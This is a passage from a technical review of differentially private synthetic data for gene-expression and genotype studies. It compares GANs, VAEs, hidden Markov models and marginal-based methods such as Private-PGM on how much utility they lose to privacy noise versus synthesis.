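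The method still needs a reasonably large cohort. With 300 patients instead of 1,000, the first pick in this example would be one of the ten decisive genes only about 2% of the time, because the 20,000 ordinary genes would together outweigh them.

Steinke and Ullman proved that any differentially private method needs data from at least about √k × log d people, up to a constant, to find the k highest of d averages. This holds even if the features are independent and the chosen ones may fall short of the best by 0.1 on average. Repeated use of the exponential mechanism achieves the same rate. For ten genes out of 20,000, √k × log d is about 31, compared with √d ≈ 141 for publishing all d averages. For ten SNPs out of 500,000, the figures are about 41 and 707. The constants are unknown, so only the ratios are informative.

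The proof uses a sum similar to the one in Homer and colleagues' attack. For each patient, it adds up how far their values exceed the population average on the k chosen genes. Genes are chosen partly because patients in the cohort happened to have high values for them, so these sums tend to be positive, and more so when there are more genes to choose from. Over the whole cohort, they total at least about k log d. But privacy requires the choice to be nearly the same if a stranger replaced any one patient, which limits each patient's sum to about √k. With n patients, n√k must therefore be at least about k log d, so n must be at least about √k log d.

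The bound applies to GANs too. If a researcher could reliably identify the ten decisive genes from a private GAN's synthetic patients, then training the GAN and selecting genes from its output would itself be a gene selection method, and it would be private by post-processing. A GAN therefore cannot do better than the bound. It will probably do much worse, because the discriminator has to learn which genes matter from noisy gradients while also learning what realistic values look like for thousands of others.

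A hospital could select genes privately and then train a small GAN on them, but the synthetic data would be useless for studying any other gene. Choosing the genes from earlier publications or a standard list uses no privacy budget. If the hospital instead chooses them by analysing its own patients' data without adding noise, the privacy guarantee no longer covers the whole process, because the list of genes depends on those patients.

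### A test on simulated associations

*DP-SNP-TIHMM* (Rahimian, 2025) compared a general-purpose generator with a method designed for the specific question being asked. The generator was a hidden Markov model, which produces a person's SNPs one after another along a chromosome. At each position the model is in one of several unobserved states, and the state influences both the value of the SNP and the state at the next position. This suits genotypes because neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. Rahimian trained the model with DP-SGD on 500 consecutive SNPs.

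The genotypes came from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection with no information about disease, so Rahimian invented a disease. Everybody with two copies of the less common variant at a randomly chosen SNP became a case and everybody else a control, with some people randomly reassigned to make the groups about equal in size. Rahimian trained one model on roughly 1,000 cases and another on roughly 1,000 controls, generated 2,000 synthetic people from each, and ranked the SNPs in the real and synthetic data by how strongly they differed between cases and controls. The test was how many of the top SNPs in the real data were also at the top in the synthetic data.

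The private models did better than chance, but an exponential mechanism built to return the top SNPs consistently beat them, even though the models had privacy budgets of ε = 10, 50 and 100. The gap was widest for the single most associated SNP. The comparison is not quite even, because the exponential mechanism's guarantee uses a slightly different definition of privacy, in which one person's record is changed rather than added or removed. Rahimian regards the two methods as complementary, because a list of ten SNPs cannot be used for any other analysis.

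The generator also did poorly when several SNPs had almost the same strength of association, as on chromosome 22, where even the models trained without privacy noise missed the top SNP. So some of the failure comes from the model rather than the noise.

### When hundreds of genes carry the signal

Classifiers could still recover the diagnosis in the leukaemia experiment, even though decisive genes are easily lost. This is probably because leukaemia types differ in hundreds of genes, not ten, so a classifier can add up many badly distorted measurements.

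In a worked example, a hospital has 500 patients with each of two diseases and measures 958 genes per patient on a scale from 0 to 1. Within each disease, every gene varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The hospital publishes each disease's average for every gene, again with ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000. The groups are half the size, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.30 on each average and 0.42 on the difference between the two diseases. A simple classifier multiplies each gene's value by that gene's noisy difference and adds up the results.

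| | Ten genes differ by 0.3 | 500 genes differ by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients ranked correctly, no noise | over 99% | over 99% |
| Patients ranked correctly, with noise | 60% | over 99% |
| Differing genes whose noisy difference has the right sign | 76% | 64% |

The first two rows give the classifier's AUC as a percentage, so guessing would score 50%.

Without noise, both pairs of diseases are easy to tell apart. With noise, the classifier almost fails on the pair that differs in ten genes, although each of those genes differs twice as much as the genes that distinguish the other pair. The other 948 genes receive random weights, which together outweigh the ten useful ones. When 500 genes differ, the classifier is still nearly perfect, because random errors on 500 genes largely cancel in the sum. But more than a third of those genes appear to differ in the wrong direction, so a biologist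 checking whether one particular gene is more active in one of the diseases would do only slightly better than by guessing.

The leukaemia results show this pattern, since diagnosis still worked but the gene lists were not preserved. It also fits Öztürk and colleagues' finding that private classifiers could keep their accuracy while relying on different genes from those that mattered in real patients. Real genes often rise and fall together, so adding up hundreds of them cancels less of the natural variation between patients than the example assumes. It still cancels the privacy noise, because the mechanism draws that noise separately for each gene.

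No one has tested this explanation for GANs. A direct test would be to train the same private generator on two diagnoses, one that depends on a few genes and one that involves hundreds, and compare the accuracy lost on each. Until someone does this, good accuracy on cancer types is weak evidence that synthetic data would also preserve a treatment response that depends on a few genes.

### A variant that five people carry

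When a variant has too few carriers, the difficulty comes from the definition of differential privacy itself. Removing one patient from the hospital's dataset of 1,000 changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all five carriers changes it by a factor of at most e^(5ε), a property called group privacy. At ε = 0.1 that factor is 1.65. If the variant's effect appeared in the synthetic data in 60% of training runs, it would also have to appear in at least 36% of runs on the 995 patients who don't carry the variant. No method can show the effect reliably under that constraint.

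We can turn this into a limit on accuracy. Suppose somebody examines the output and tries to decide whether the k carriers were in the data, and is right with the same probability a in both cases. They then answer "present" with probability a when the carriers are there and 1 − a when they are not, so a can be at most e^(kε)(1 − a). With δ = 0, this gives

$$a\le\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}}{1+e^{k\varepsilon}}.$$

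| Carriers | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small δ barely changes these figures for five carriers. The limit is severe at ε = 0.1 but almost disappears at ε = 1, where differential privacy no longer prevents a release from revealing that five carriers exist. If a hospital published only the number of carriers, with enough noise to satisfy ε = 1, the count would typically be off by one or two people, so five carriers would be visible.

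A GAN is far from that ideal, because it has to learn everything else about the patients at the same time. Its own limit follows from the formula in Xie and colleagues that relates the noise multiplier to the number of training steps. Suppose that the five carriers pull the discriminator's weights in the same direction at every step, each with a gradient of the full clipping length C. Each carrier enters a fraction q of the T batches, so k carriers contribute a total pull of kqTC. The noise along the same direction adds up to about σC√T. Dividing one by the other and substituting the formula for σ gives

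$$\frac{kqTC}{\sigma C\sqrt T}=\frac{k\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

The ratio of the carriers' pull to the noise doesn't depend on the batch size, the number of steps or the size of the cohort. With δ = 1/100,000 and ε = 1, five carriers produce a pull 0.74 times as large as the noise, and it takes about 20 carriers to reach three times the noise. At ε = 10, five carriers would reach about seven times the noise. These figures are a best case. In practice a patient's gradient reflects thousands of measurements, so only a small part of it concerns the variant, and the direction of that part changes as the generator improves.

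Many columns make the problem worse. If the hospital published, at ε = 1, how many people in its cohort of 1,000 carry each of 500,000 variants, the Gaussian noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 3,400 people. A rare variant among many common ones combines both difficulties, because few rows and few columns are informative.

Direct evidence on what happens to people with rare traits in private synthetic data is more limited than the theory. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of synthetic cancer images, notes that differentially private generation can protect outliers against attempts to link records, but probably also weakens their statistical signal. In the leukaemia experiment, the patterns of the three rare diseases were lost first.

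In Rahimian's results, the private hidden Markov model smoothed the real variant frequencies at ε = 1. The peaks were too low and the low values too high, so rare variants looked more common than they were. The larger of the two models compared at ε = 1 smoothed the frequencies more. The frequencies moved closer to the real ones as ε rose to 10.

Before training, Rahimian removed every position where only one person in the data had a variation, since a model cannot learn a correlation from a single example. This does no harm with a public dataset, but with confidential data the removal would itself break the differential privacy guarantee, because adding one more person with the same variant would bring the column back. Rahimian acknowledges that selecting SNPs before training poses a privacy risk.

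### Rare variants are useful and identifying

Rare variants are hard to publish safely because few people carry them, which is also why they interest geneticists. *PRISM-G* (Correa Rojo, Moreau and Ertaylan, 2026) proposes a privacy score for synthetic genomes that treats rare variants as a source of risk. Part of the score measures whether uncommon variants appear more often in the synthetic data than expected. Another part measures whether rare variants can reveal who was in the training data. On a panel of 65,535 SNPs, this component was 0.555 out of 1 for a restricted Boltzmann machine (an older two-layer neural network) and 0.003 for a GAN.

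By this measure the GAN looks much safer, but a generator that failed to reproduce rare variants would also score low, and its data would be useless for studying them. On a smaller panel of 10,000 SNPs, both models generated uncommon variants more often than expected, but the Boltzmann machine still had the highest score for this component. None of the generators in this comparison had a differential privacy guarantee.

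*GenProtect-V* (2025) describes a variational autoencoder that has a differentially private encoder and deliberately smooths rare variants to reduce this kind of leakage. The model's developers report better PRISM-G scores than earlier methods, with similar or better allele frequencies and association results. Smoothing lowers the risk to carriers of rare variants, but it removes detail that researchers studying those variants would want.

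### Genotype generators without a privacy guarantee

Genotype data are a harder test of both kinds of sparsity than expression data, because they have more columns and because geneticists often look for a few decisive positions. The main tool is the genome-wide association study, which tests each SNP separately for a difference in frequency between people with and without a trait. Most of the synthetic data experiments so far have not used differential privacy, so they show what a generator can lose even without added noise.

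*On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data* (Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2021) compared six generators on 1,000 SNPs from chromosome 13: three GANs, a statistical model of how chromosomes recombine between generations, a restricted Boltzmann machine, and a restricted Boltzmann machine trained with extra records from the recombination model. The datasets covered 117 people from Utah, 120 Han Chinese people from Beijing, and 2,504 people from 26 populations.

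The two plain GANs did worst. Their variant frequencies looked random, even on the largest dataset. Oprisanu and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and synthetic frequencies, where 0 is a perfect match. The gap was between 0.37 and 0.58 for the basic GAN. For a Wasserstein GAN, it was 0.10 and 0.14 on the two small datasets and 0.28 on the large one. The choice of GAN can therefore make a large difference to the quality of synthetic genotype data even before any privacy protection is added.

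The recombination model matched the frequencies best, with a mismatch of at most 0.04, but it protected privacy poorly. In the two small datasets, the strongest membership inference attack beat random guessing for more than 90% of its targets with each of three of the four data summaries available to the attacker. The Wasserstein GAN leaked much less information on average, but some individuals remained vulnerable. Because nobody could predict which ones, Oprisanu and colleagues concluded that synthetic data alone are not a reliable defence.

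Wang, Min and Vaidya found in *Exploring the use of Artificial Genomes for Genome-wide Association Studies* that matching frequencies is much easier than preserving associations. They tested CTGAN, a GAN for tables with categorical columns, and DNADiffusion, a diffusion model for DNA sequences. One dataset had 2,400 people from the 1000 Genomes Project and a simulated trait. The other had 940 people from OpenSNP, a site where people shared their genotypes, with eye colour as the trait. About half of the SNPs in the first dataset were significantly associated with the simulated trait.

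On the 1000 Genomes data, filling in missing SNPs using CTGAN's records gave an error within 2% of the error from real data. But only 66% of the SNPs kept their status as significant or not significant, compared with about 50% from guessing. On the eye colour data, 56% did. For DNADiffusion, the figures were 45% on the 1000 Genomes data and 56% on the eye colour data.

The two generators made opposite errors on the 1000 Genomes data. CTGAN preserved the status of 78% of the significant SNPs but made half of the non-significant ones appear significant. DNADiffusion preserved the status of 81% of the non-significant SNPs but only 19% of the significant ones, so it missed most of the real associations.

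Some of CTGAN's false alarms may arise because Wang and colleagues generated 5,000 synthetic people after training on at most 1,800 people from this dataset. A larger sample makes small differences statistically significant, including those the generator introduced by accident. Privacy noise would add more of these accidental differences, as Montoya Perez and colleagues found with other private data.

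As with gene expression, synthetic data preserve a signal better when many SNPs share it. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Genomic Data Generation via Correlation-Guided and Privacy-Preserving Diffusion*, used synthetic genotypes to predict which population a person came from. Three classifiers averaged 95% accuracy with real data and 89% with synthetic data. Ancestry leaves small traces at many positions, so losing some of them does little damage. These results come from a diffusion model trained without differential privacy, which the team plans to add.

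### Repairing noisy genotypes with public frequencies

Jiang, Ji and Ayday, in *PROVGEN*, take a different approach. They do not train a generator at all, but add noise directly to people's genotypes and then repair some of the damage with information that is already public. The result is meant for checking a published association study, not for new research. PROVGEN works in four steps:

1. Write each SNP as two bits, with 00 for no copies of the rarer variant, 01 for one copy and 11 for two.
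2. Flip bits at random, with probabilities that depend on how SNPs correlate in a public reference dataset.
3. For each SNP, compare the frequency of the rarer variant in the noisy data with its published frequency, and flip as few further bits as possible to make them agree.
4. Turn the bits back into genotypes, and treat the meaningless code 10 as one copy.

The repair restores averages but not individual records. On eye colour data with 401 people and 28,396 SNPs, 34% of the values were wrong at the strictest privacy setting, but the average error in a SNP's mean was 0.0006. Adding noise to each person's SNPs separately, without the repair, made fewer values wrong (22%) but raised the average error in a SNP's mean to 0.23. A researcher who needs only the frequencies therefore gets nearly exact answers from PROVGEN.

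Jiang and colleagues then checked whether the repaired data could be used to detect errors in a published study. They counted how many of the SNPs reported as significant were still significant in the shared data, both for a correct report and for one with deliberate errors. On two datasets of 60 people each, the gap between the two reports reached 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the dataset and the type of error. Without the repair, it rarely exceeded 0.2.

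The differential privacy guarantee covers only the noisy genotypes from the second step. The third step uses the cohort's exact variant frequencies, and Homer and colleagues used exact frequencies of this kind to detect individuals. Jiang and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee for releasing both together, but argue that US research policy already permits publishing the frequencies. They also tested a version that adds noise to the frequencies. It has a combined guarantee and detected errors only slightly less well.

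The privacy budgets in the experiments, ε from 1 to 5, are equivalents for a single SNP, not for a person. If each of 9,091 SNPs had its own budget of 1, simple composition would bound the total for one person only at ε = 9,091. The attacks did little better than guessing on the eye colour data, but on a dataset of 60 people with hair colour as the trait, the best attack was right 75% to 83% of the time.

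Jiang and colleagues also tested a GAN without privacy noise for comparison. On one of the 60-person datasets, 51 of the 60 synthetic people it generated were identical, and its data could not be used to detect errors in a study. Two established private methods for tables, DPSyn and PrivBayes, could handle only about 100 to 140 SNPs before the computation became too slow. So the private methods that do best on ordinary tables may not run on genotype data with a realistic number of SNPs.

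### No private GAN result for genotypes

In 2021, Oprisanu and colleagues knew of no differentially private generative model for genomic data. Rahimian's hidden Markov model has since partly filled that gap. It trains with DP-SGD, so the privacy guarantee covers everything it learns, but not the choice of SNPs.

| Study | Method | People | SNPs | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oprisanu and colleagues | Six generators, three of them GANs | 117 to 2,504 | 1,000 | None |
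| Wang and colleagues | CTGAN and DNADiffusion | 940 and 2,400 | 200 to 1,000 | None |
| Correa Rojo and colleagues | GAN, Boltzmann machine and a logic-based generator | 2,504 | 10,000 and 65,535 | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Noisy genotypes with repaired frequencies | 60 to 401 | 9,091 to 28,396 | Covers the noisy genotypes, but not their release with exact frequencies |
| Rahimian | Hidden Markov model | 2,548 | 100 to 500 | Covers training, but not the choice of SNPs |

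In Rahimian's experiments, private training also made the model worse at reproducing correlations between SNPs. In data from the best version of the model without noise, the SNP most strongly correlated with a given SNP was the correct one in 61% of cases. At ε = 10 this fell to 31%, and raising ε to 100 brought no improvement. The noise should be far smaller at ε = 100, which suggests that clipping or the fixed training settings cause much of the loss.

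A baseline in the same experiments splits its privacy budget evenly across the SNPs and randomises each person's values one at a time. With 500 SNPs and a total of ε = 10, each SNP gets ε = 0.02 and keeps its true value with probability 33.8%, compared with 33.3% for a random choice among 0, 1 and 2. The baseline's frequencies looked like random noise, and it recovered the links between SNPs well only at ε = 5,000.

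None of these studies trained a GAN with differential privacy on SNPs, and there may be no published experiment that does. *Generating synthetic genotypes using diffusion models* describes another recent generator without differential privacy, and proposes instead that the database's administrators keep the model private and supply only samples. The accuracy lost by adding noise to a GAN trained on genotypes is therefore unmeasured. The basic GANs in these comparisons already lost much of the signal without any noise, so a single accuracy figure for a private GAN would not show how much of the loss came from the privacy noise.

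## How much of the loss comes from the noise and how much from the GAN

A private GAN can produce poor data because the noise damaged its training, or because it would have produced poor data anyway. A larger privacy budget helps only if the noise is to blame. To find out, a hospital needs three scores on the same test: U_real for the real data, U_0 for data from the generator trained without noise, and U_ε for data from the same generator trained with it. The total loss then splits in two:

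$$U_{\text{real}}-U_{\varepsilon}=\underbrace{(U_{\text{real}}-U_0)}_{\text{synthesis loss}}+\underbrace{(U_0-U_{\varepsilon})}_{\text{noise cost}}$$

Many studies report only U_real and U_ε, which are not enough to separate the loss caused by noise from the loss caused by the GAN. Suppose a classifier scores 0.90 after training on real patients and 0.60 after training on synthetic patients from a private GAN. The noise caused nearly all of the loss if the same GAN would have scored 0.88 without it, but hardly any if the GAN would have scored 0.62. The score without noise has to come from the same GAN because synthesis loss varies widely from one GAN to another.

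### Hospital records, where noise did most of the damage

All three scores are available for a GAN that Chin-Cheong, Sutter and Vogt (2020), in *Generation of Differentially Private Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records*, trained on hospital stays in New Zealand. The data had 828 columns, including age, length of stay, diagnoses and procedures, and the task was to predict whether a patient would soon return to hospital. They compared three GANs without noise and chose WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with a loss penalty that limits how steeply the discriminator's score changes. They then retrained it with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000.

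| | Real data | GAN without noise | GAN with noise | Synthesis loss | Noise cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.761 | 0.661 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| Accuracy | 0.717 | 0.694 | 0.603 | 0.023 | 0.091 |

The loss from noise is about two and a half times the loss from synthesis on AUC and four times on accuracy. Chin-Cheong and colleagues describe the private scores as about 13% below the non-private ones, but this understates the loss, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The GAN's data gave an AUC 0.261 above that level without noise and 0.161 above it with noise, so the noise removed 38% of the predictive signal. The loss from noise was between 0.07 and 0.11 for men, for women and for each of three age groups.

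This happened with 2.4 million training rows, or about 2,900 per column, compared with 1.2 per column in the leukaemia data. The noise on the averaged gradient is inversely proportional to nε, and nε is about 200 times as large here as for the leukaemia cohort at ε = 10. A GAN that had learned something useful from 1,181 patients would therefore probably lose more to the noise than this one did. The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because each row is a hospital stay, so the ε for a patient with five stays is about 5.

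In this experiment, the loss attributed to noise includes the effects of everything that private training changed. DP-SGD clipped the gradients as well as adding noise, and the privacy budget ran out after 20 passes through the data, while the GAN without noise could train for longer. The private GAN never stabilized, so the team saved a version after each pass and kept the best one. Choosing the best version requires a comparison with real data that their privacy accounting does not appear to include, so the true loss from private training may be somewhat higher.

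### Gene expression, and two generators with opposite problems

The closest equivalent for gene expression is the benchmark by Öztürk and colleagues. It grew out of a 2025 contest at CAMDA, an annual conference on the analysis of large biological datasets, where teams submitted generators of synthetic patients. The data covered 978 landmark genes in two cohorts, one of 1,094 people with five subtypes of breast cancer and one of 5,222 people with twelve types of cancer. The organisers set aside 824 people from the larger cohort for testing privacy attacks. CAMDA lists smaller cohorts of 1,089 and 4,323 people, which Filienko and colleagues used.

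The eleven methods in the benchmark are the organisers' baselines, the contestants' entries and two methods the organisers added after the contest. The team split each cohort into five parts, trained every generator on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. To measure utility, they divided each generator's synthetic-to-real score by the score of the same classifier trained on real data. A relative score of 1 therefore means no loss, and a non-private generator's shortfall from 1 is its synthesis loss. The score is F1, which falls when a classifier misses patients of a given type or wrongly assigns others to that type.

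| Generator | Cohort | Relative F1 without noise | Relative F1 with noise | Synthesis loss | Noise cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, ε = 4 | Breast cancer | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| VAE, ε = 4 | Twelve cancers | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| CTGAN, ε = 50 | Breast cancer | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| CTGAN, ε = 50 | Twelve cancers | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| WGAN-GP | Breast cancer | 0.94 | not run | 0.06 | unknown |
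| WGAN-GP | Twelve cancers | 0.98 | not run | 0.02 | unknown |
| Private-PGM, ε = 4 | Breast cancer | not run | 0.85 | unknown | unknown |
| Private-PGM, ε = 4 | Twelve cancers | not run | 0.91 | unknown | unknown |

Wang and colleagues tested a VAE and CTGAN, a GAN for mixed tables, on genotypes from two cohorts. Without noise, the VAE lost almost nothing, while CTGAN's relative AUC was about 0.5 on both cohorts, which is close to guessing. With noise, the VAE's score on breast cancer fell by half to 0.47, and CTGAN's fell to 0.31. The noise reduced the VAE's score more, even though CTGAN's private score was lower.

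Noise badly damaged CTGAN's output, even though its F1 score barely fell. Öztürk and colleagues also measured how much the activity of 50 standard gene sets varied between patients. In CTGAN's breast cancer data, this variance was 63% of the real variance without noise and 3% with it. In its data for the twelve cancers, it fell from 98% to 3%. The private CTGAN was generating nearly the same patient every time. The F1 score had little room to fall because it was already very low without noise, as was the leukaemia GAN's gene recovery rate, at below 20%.

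The private CTGAN also had a much larger privacy budget than the other methods. It finds each gene's range privately before training, and with 978 genes this used so much of the budget that training was unstable or failed below ε = 45. Private-PGM had an easier task because the benchmark, like the leukaemia study, did not protect the quartile boundaries that Private-PGM used.

WGAN-GP, the type of GAN that worked on the New Zealand records, kept 94% and 98% of the real-data score and recovered many of the differentially expressed genes. A GAN can therefore have a small synthesis loss on about a thousand patients and a thousand genes. But the benchmark has no private version of WGAN-GP, so it doesn't measure how much loss noise would add to a GAN that works on gene expression. The VAE's loss is the closest available estimate, because the VAE also trains with DP-SGD. A GAN may do worse, since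 noise also disrupts the balance between its two networks.

A contestant's diffusion model helps to separate the effect of clipping from that of noise. It used DP-SGD and clipped each gradient to a maximum length of 1, but its noise multiplier was 0.00001. That gives no real privacy, so the benchmark classes the model as non-private. It scored 0.95 and 0.99, so clipping alone did little damage to this model. The VAE clipped at 0.1, which could distort its gradients more, so the result may not apply to it.

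The VAE lost less than half as much utility to noise on the twelve-cancer cohort as on the cohort with five subtypes of one cancer. The twelve-cancer cohort has four times as many patients, which reduces the effect of the noise, but its classes are also easier to tell apart, and the benchmark can't separate the two effects.

### Did Private-PGM have the highest utility?

Private-PGM had the highest utility of the three methods with a formal privacy guarantee, but a multivariate normal model had the highest utility overall. That model calculates the average of each gene and the covariance of every pair of genes within each cancer type, then draws synthetic patients from the resulting normal distribution. Its relative F1 was 1.00 on both cohorts, meaning that a classifier trained on its synthetic patients did as well as one trained on real patients. The diffusion model and both non-private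 VAEs also had higher utility than Private-PGM.

Private-PGM was not run without noise in this benchmark, so its total loss of 0.15 on breast cancer and 0.09 on the twelve cancers could come from the noise or the synthesis. Its model leaves out direct links between genes, and no privacy budget can remove the synthesis loss this causes. In the leukaemia experiment, Private-PGM recovered only a mediocre share of the gene lists even without noise.

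The result also provides little evidence about private GANs in general. Private-PGM beat a private VAE and a private version of a GAN that had failed without noise, but the comparison did not include a private WGAN-GP.

### GANs that fail without any noise

CTGAN models each numerical column as a mixture of bell curves, and its discriminator evaluates records in groups of ten. Öztürk and colleagues suspect that these design choices suit tables with both numerical and categorical columns better than a thousand continuous gene measurements.

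The choice of GAN also mattered a great deal without differential privacy. *GAN-based data augmentation for transcriptomics* (2023) compared GANs on 20,531 genes and 6,499 training samples from a public cancer collection. Recall is the share of real samples that fall within the range of the synthetic ones, and precision is the share of synthetic samples that fall within the range of the real ones. A plain GAN had a recall of 0, so it had collapsed onto a small part of the data. WGAN-GP had a recall of 0.49 and a precision of 0.99. Even the better GAN therefore produced realistic samples but missed about half of the variety in the real data, a loss that may not show up in a classifier's score.

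*Synthetic RNA-seq cohorts for data sharing* (2026) tested three non-private generators on the full set of genes, in cohorts of patients with lung cancer, sepsis and childhood inflammatory bowel disease. One was a CTGAN trained on principal components, a small number of weighted sums of genes that capture most of the variation. The GAN did poorly on most measures of gene recovery and prediction, even though this compression should make its task much easier. In the two cohorts with two groups of patients, a multivariate normal model recovered 65% and 43% of the differentially expressed genes, and dbTwin, a method that does not use deep learning, recovered 79% and 92%. Classifiers trained on data from either of these two methods matched the AUC of those trained on real data, although the normal model missed over half of the differentially expressed genes in one cohort.

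The cohorts in *SynOmicsBench* are closer in size to a single hospital's, with at most 311 patients. The benchmark compared CTGAN with a VAE and several statistical methods, none of them differentially private. *A unified benchmark of synthetic data generation for clinical transcriptomic cancer cohorts*, the paper on the benchmark, found that no method was best at everything. A Gaussian copula, which models each column separately and links them through a multivariate normal distribution, was the most balanced. Avatar, which builds each synthetic patient from a real patient's nearest neighbours, came second. The synthetic data usually got the direction of a biological effect right but understated its size, and results varied between repeated runs. The noise added for differential privacy would worsen both problems.

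CTGAN did well in one test of *SynthCraft* (2026), a software assistant for making synthetic health data. It was one of three generators whose cancer data predicted tumour purity about as well as real data did. The test used a set of genes that earlier research had linked to purity, so CTGAN's output had to be accurate only for those genes.

### Why one measurement can beat thousands of noisy steps

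Private-PGM avoids training on the patients altogether. Once it has added noise to its tables of counts, it finds the probability model whose own tables come closest to the noisy ones. To make a synthetic patient, it draws a disease from that model, then a quartile for every gene from that disease's probabilities. With the tables used for gene expression, the model has a simple form:

$$\Pr(y,x_1,\dots,x_d)=\Pr(y)\prod_{j=1}^{d}\Pr(x_j\mid y),$$

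where y is the disease and x_j is the quartile of gene j. Once the disease is fixed, every gene varies independently of the others.

The fitting step also removes some of the noise. For 978 genes at ε = 4, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 57 patients, by a rough calculation. The average cell holds only 44 patients, because the 875 breast cancer patients in the training set are spread over five subtypes and four quartiles. Each of the 978 gene tables also gives an estimate of how many patients have each subtype. This estimate is the sum of four noisy counts, so it is off by about 115 patients. The fitted model must have a single number for each subtype, and if the fit roughly averages the 978 estimates, the error falls to about 4 patients. This averaging does not improve the counts for any particular gene.

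Fitting Private-PGM's model and sampling from it don't use the patients' data, so by post-processing they use none of the privacy budget. The analyst can fit the model for as long as necessary, restart or try different settings. Training a GAN uses part of the budget at every discriminator step and has to stop when the budget runs out. Private-PGM also needs no clipping, because each patient can change only one cell of each table by exactly one.

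Adding noise thousands of times does not by itself reduce accuracy. Under standard accounting for the Gaussian mechanism, T releases with noise σ√T each use the same total privacy budget as one release with noise σ. If all T releases measured the same quantity, their average would have noise σ√T/√T = σ, the same as the single release. DP-SGD gets only part of this benefit because the quantity it measures changes during training. As the discriminator's weights change, so does the generator's output, and a gradient from step 10 is computed on different networks from those at step 1,000. The noise from the early steps therefore cannot be averaged away as it could be in repeated measurements of a fixed table.

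A method that measures the data only once can still lose much of its utility. Another contestant in the CAMDA benchmark grouped the patients into clusters and released one noisy average for each gene in each cluster. On breast cancer, its relative F1 fell from 0.83 without noise to 0.29 with it, even though the ε of 4 covered only the averages, not the clustering. The loss was large because the sensitivity was high. Each patient's expression profile could have a length of up to 369, so in a cluster of 175 patients the classical rule gives noise of about 2.6 on each average. The benchmark counts a gene as differentially expressed if the groups differ by only 0.5 on the same scale.

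Most of that length is the ordinary activity level of each gene, which all the patients share. Private-PGM doesn't need to protect these levels, because the unprotected quartile boundaries already contain them. Part of its advantage therefore comes from information that would use up privacy budget in a real release.

### The contest that ranked marginals above a GAN

NIST's *2018 Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge* had already compared the two approaches using contestants' working generators, all of which had to satisfy differential privacy. The top three methods all measure small tables and build the data from them. The team RMcKenna won with a method that became MST, which uses Private-PGM. DPSyn, an earlier form of PrivSyn, came second, and PrivBayes came third. The team Gardn999 came fourth, and UCLANESL came fifth with a private Wasserstein GAN.

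According to *Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models*, the GAN had won an earlier NIST challenge, where contestants only proposed methods. The contest in which UCLANESL placed fifth was meant for public safety data. Its ranking reflects total utility, so it cannot show whether the noise or the GAN caused that result.

Chen and colleagues used this team's code for their leukaemia GAN, with its default settings. *Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models* lists the defaults as batches of 64 and 20 passes through the data. If the leukaemia run kept them, the discriminator took fewer than 400 steps, even in the run without noise. Bie and colleagues trained their non-private GANs on digits for 45,000 steps. The leukaemia GAN may have failed largely because its training was too short, in which case longer training alone could reduce its synthesis loss. The team's preliminary tuning did not help, but they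 do not say which settings they tried.

### Neural networks without noisy gradients

Recent work suggests that the weakness comes from how the noise reaches the network rather than from neural networks themselves. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2026) introduces MargNet, a neural generator that learns from noisy tables. MargNet starts with a noisy table for each column, then repeatedly uses the exponential mechanism to pick a pair of columns that the generator reproduces badly, measures that pair with noise, and trains the generator to match every table measured so far. Selecting the pairs uses a tenth of the privacy budget, and the measurements use the rest. Training on the noisy tables uses no additional budget, as with Private-PGM.

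MargNet has the same generator network as the private CTGAN it was compared with, which trains with DP-SGD. On three ordinary tables with 15 to 42 columns, the private CTGAN was almost useless at ε of 5 or less, while MargNet came close to AIM by ε = 10. AIM, a marginal method that also uses Private-PGM, was still the best method on these tables.

MargNet did better than AIM when most pairs of columns were strongly correlated. Chen, Gong and Wang generated tables in which every pair had a correlation of 0.8. With 50 columns and ε = 10, the average error on pairs was 0.121 for MargNet and 0.163 for AIM. AIM's graphical model has to group related columns, and the number of possible combinations in a group multiplies with each added column, so AIM must leave many pairs out. On the 30-column table, it measured about a fifth of the pairs.

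MargNet may not work as well on expression data as on the artificial tables, even though genes are often strongly correlated. Those tables had 16,000 to 160,000 records and at most 50 columns. With a cohort of a thousand patients, MargNet could accurately measure only a few gene pairs under differential privacy.

### Wide tables and small cohorts

The strongest case for private GANs is that marginal methods slow down as tables gain columns. *Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models* reports experiments with about 21,000 trained models and a one-hour limit on training. On artificial data with 16,000 records, MST took 36 minutes for 128 columns and PrivBayes took 34 minutes for 256, and neither finished the next larger size within the hour. A private Wasserstein GAN handled 1,024 columns in 24 minutes, and PATE-GAN took 10.

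MST and PrivBayes are slow because they search for the pairs or groups of columns worth measuring. The gene expression studies avoid this search by measuring each gene only with the disease, which lets Private-PGM run on 978 genes but loses the links between genes. In the CAMDA breast cancer data, Private-PGM produced no gene pairs with a correlation above 0.5. WGAN-GP without noise kept many of the real pairs above that level, though it also added many false ones. A GAN could therefore have an advantage here if it could keep those links once noise was added.

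The same experiments give little reason to expect that. On a table where neighbouring columns had a correlation of 0.5, PATE-GAN's synthetic data had a correlation of about 0.3. On tables with a few dozen columns, the private Wasserstein GAN needed at least 4,000 to 8,000 records before its columns even resembled the real ones. PATE-GAN did preserve relationships between pairs of columns in census data better than MST, but only with more than 8,000 records. Most hospitals' cohorts are far smaller than this, although the thresholds might fall with better settings, since the experiments used each method's defaults.

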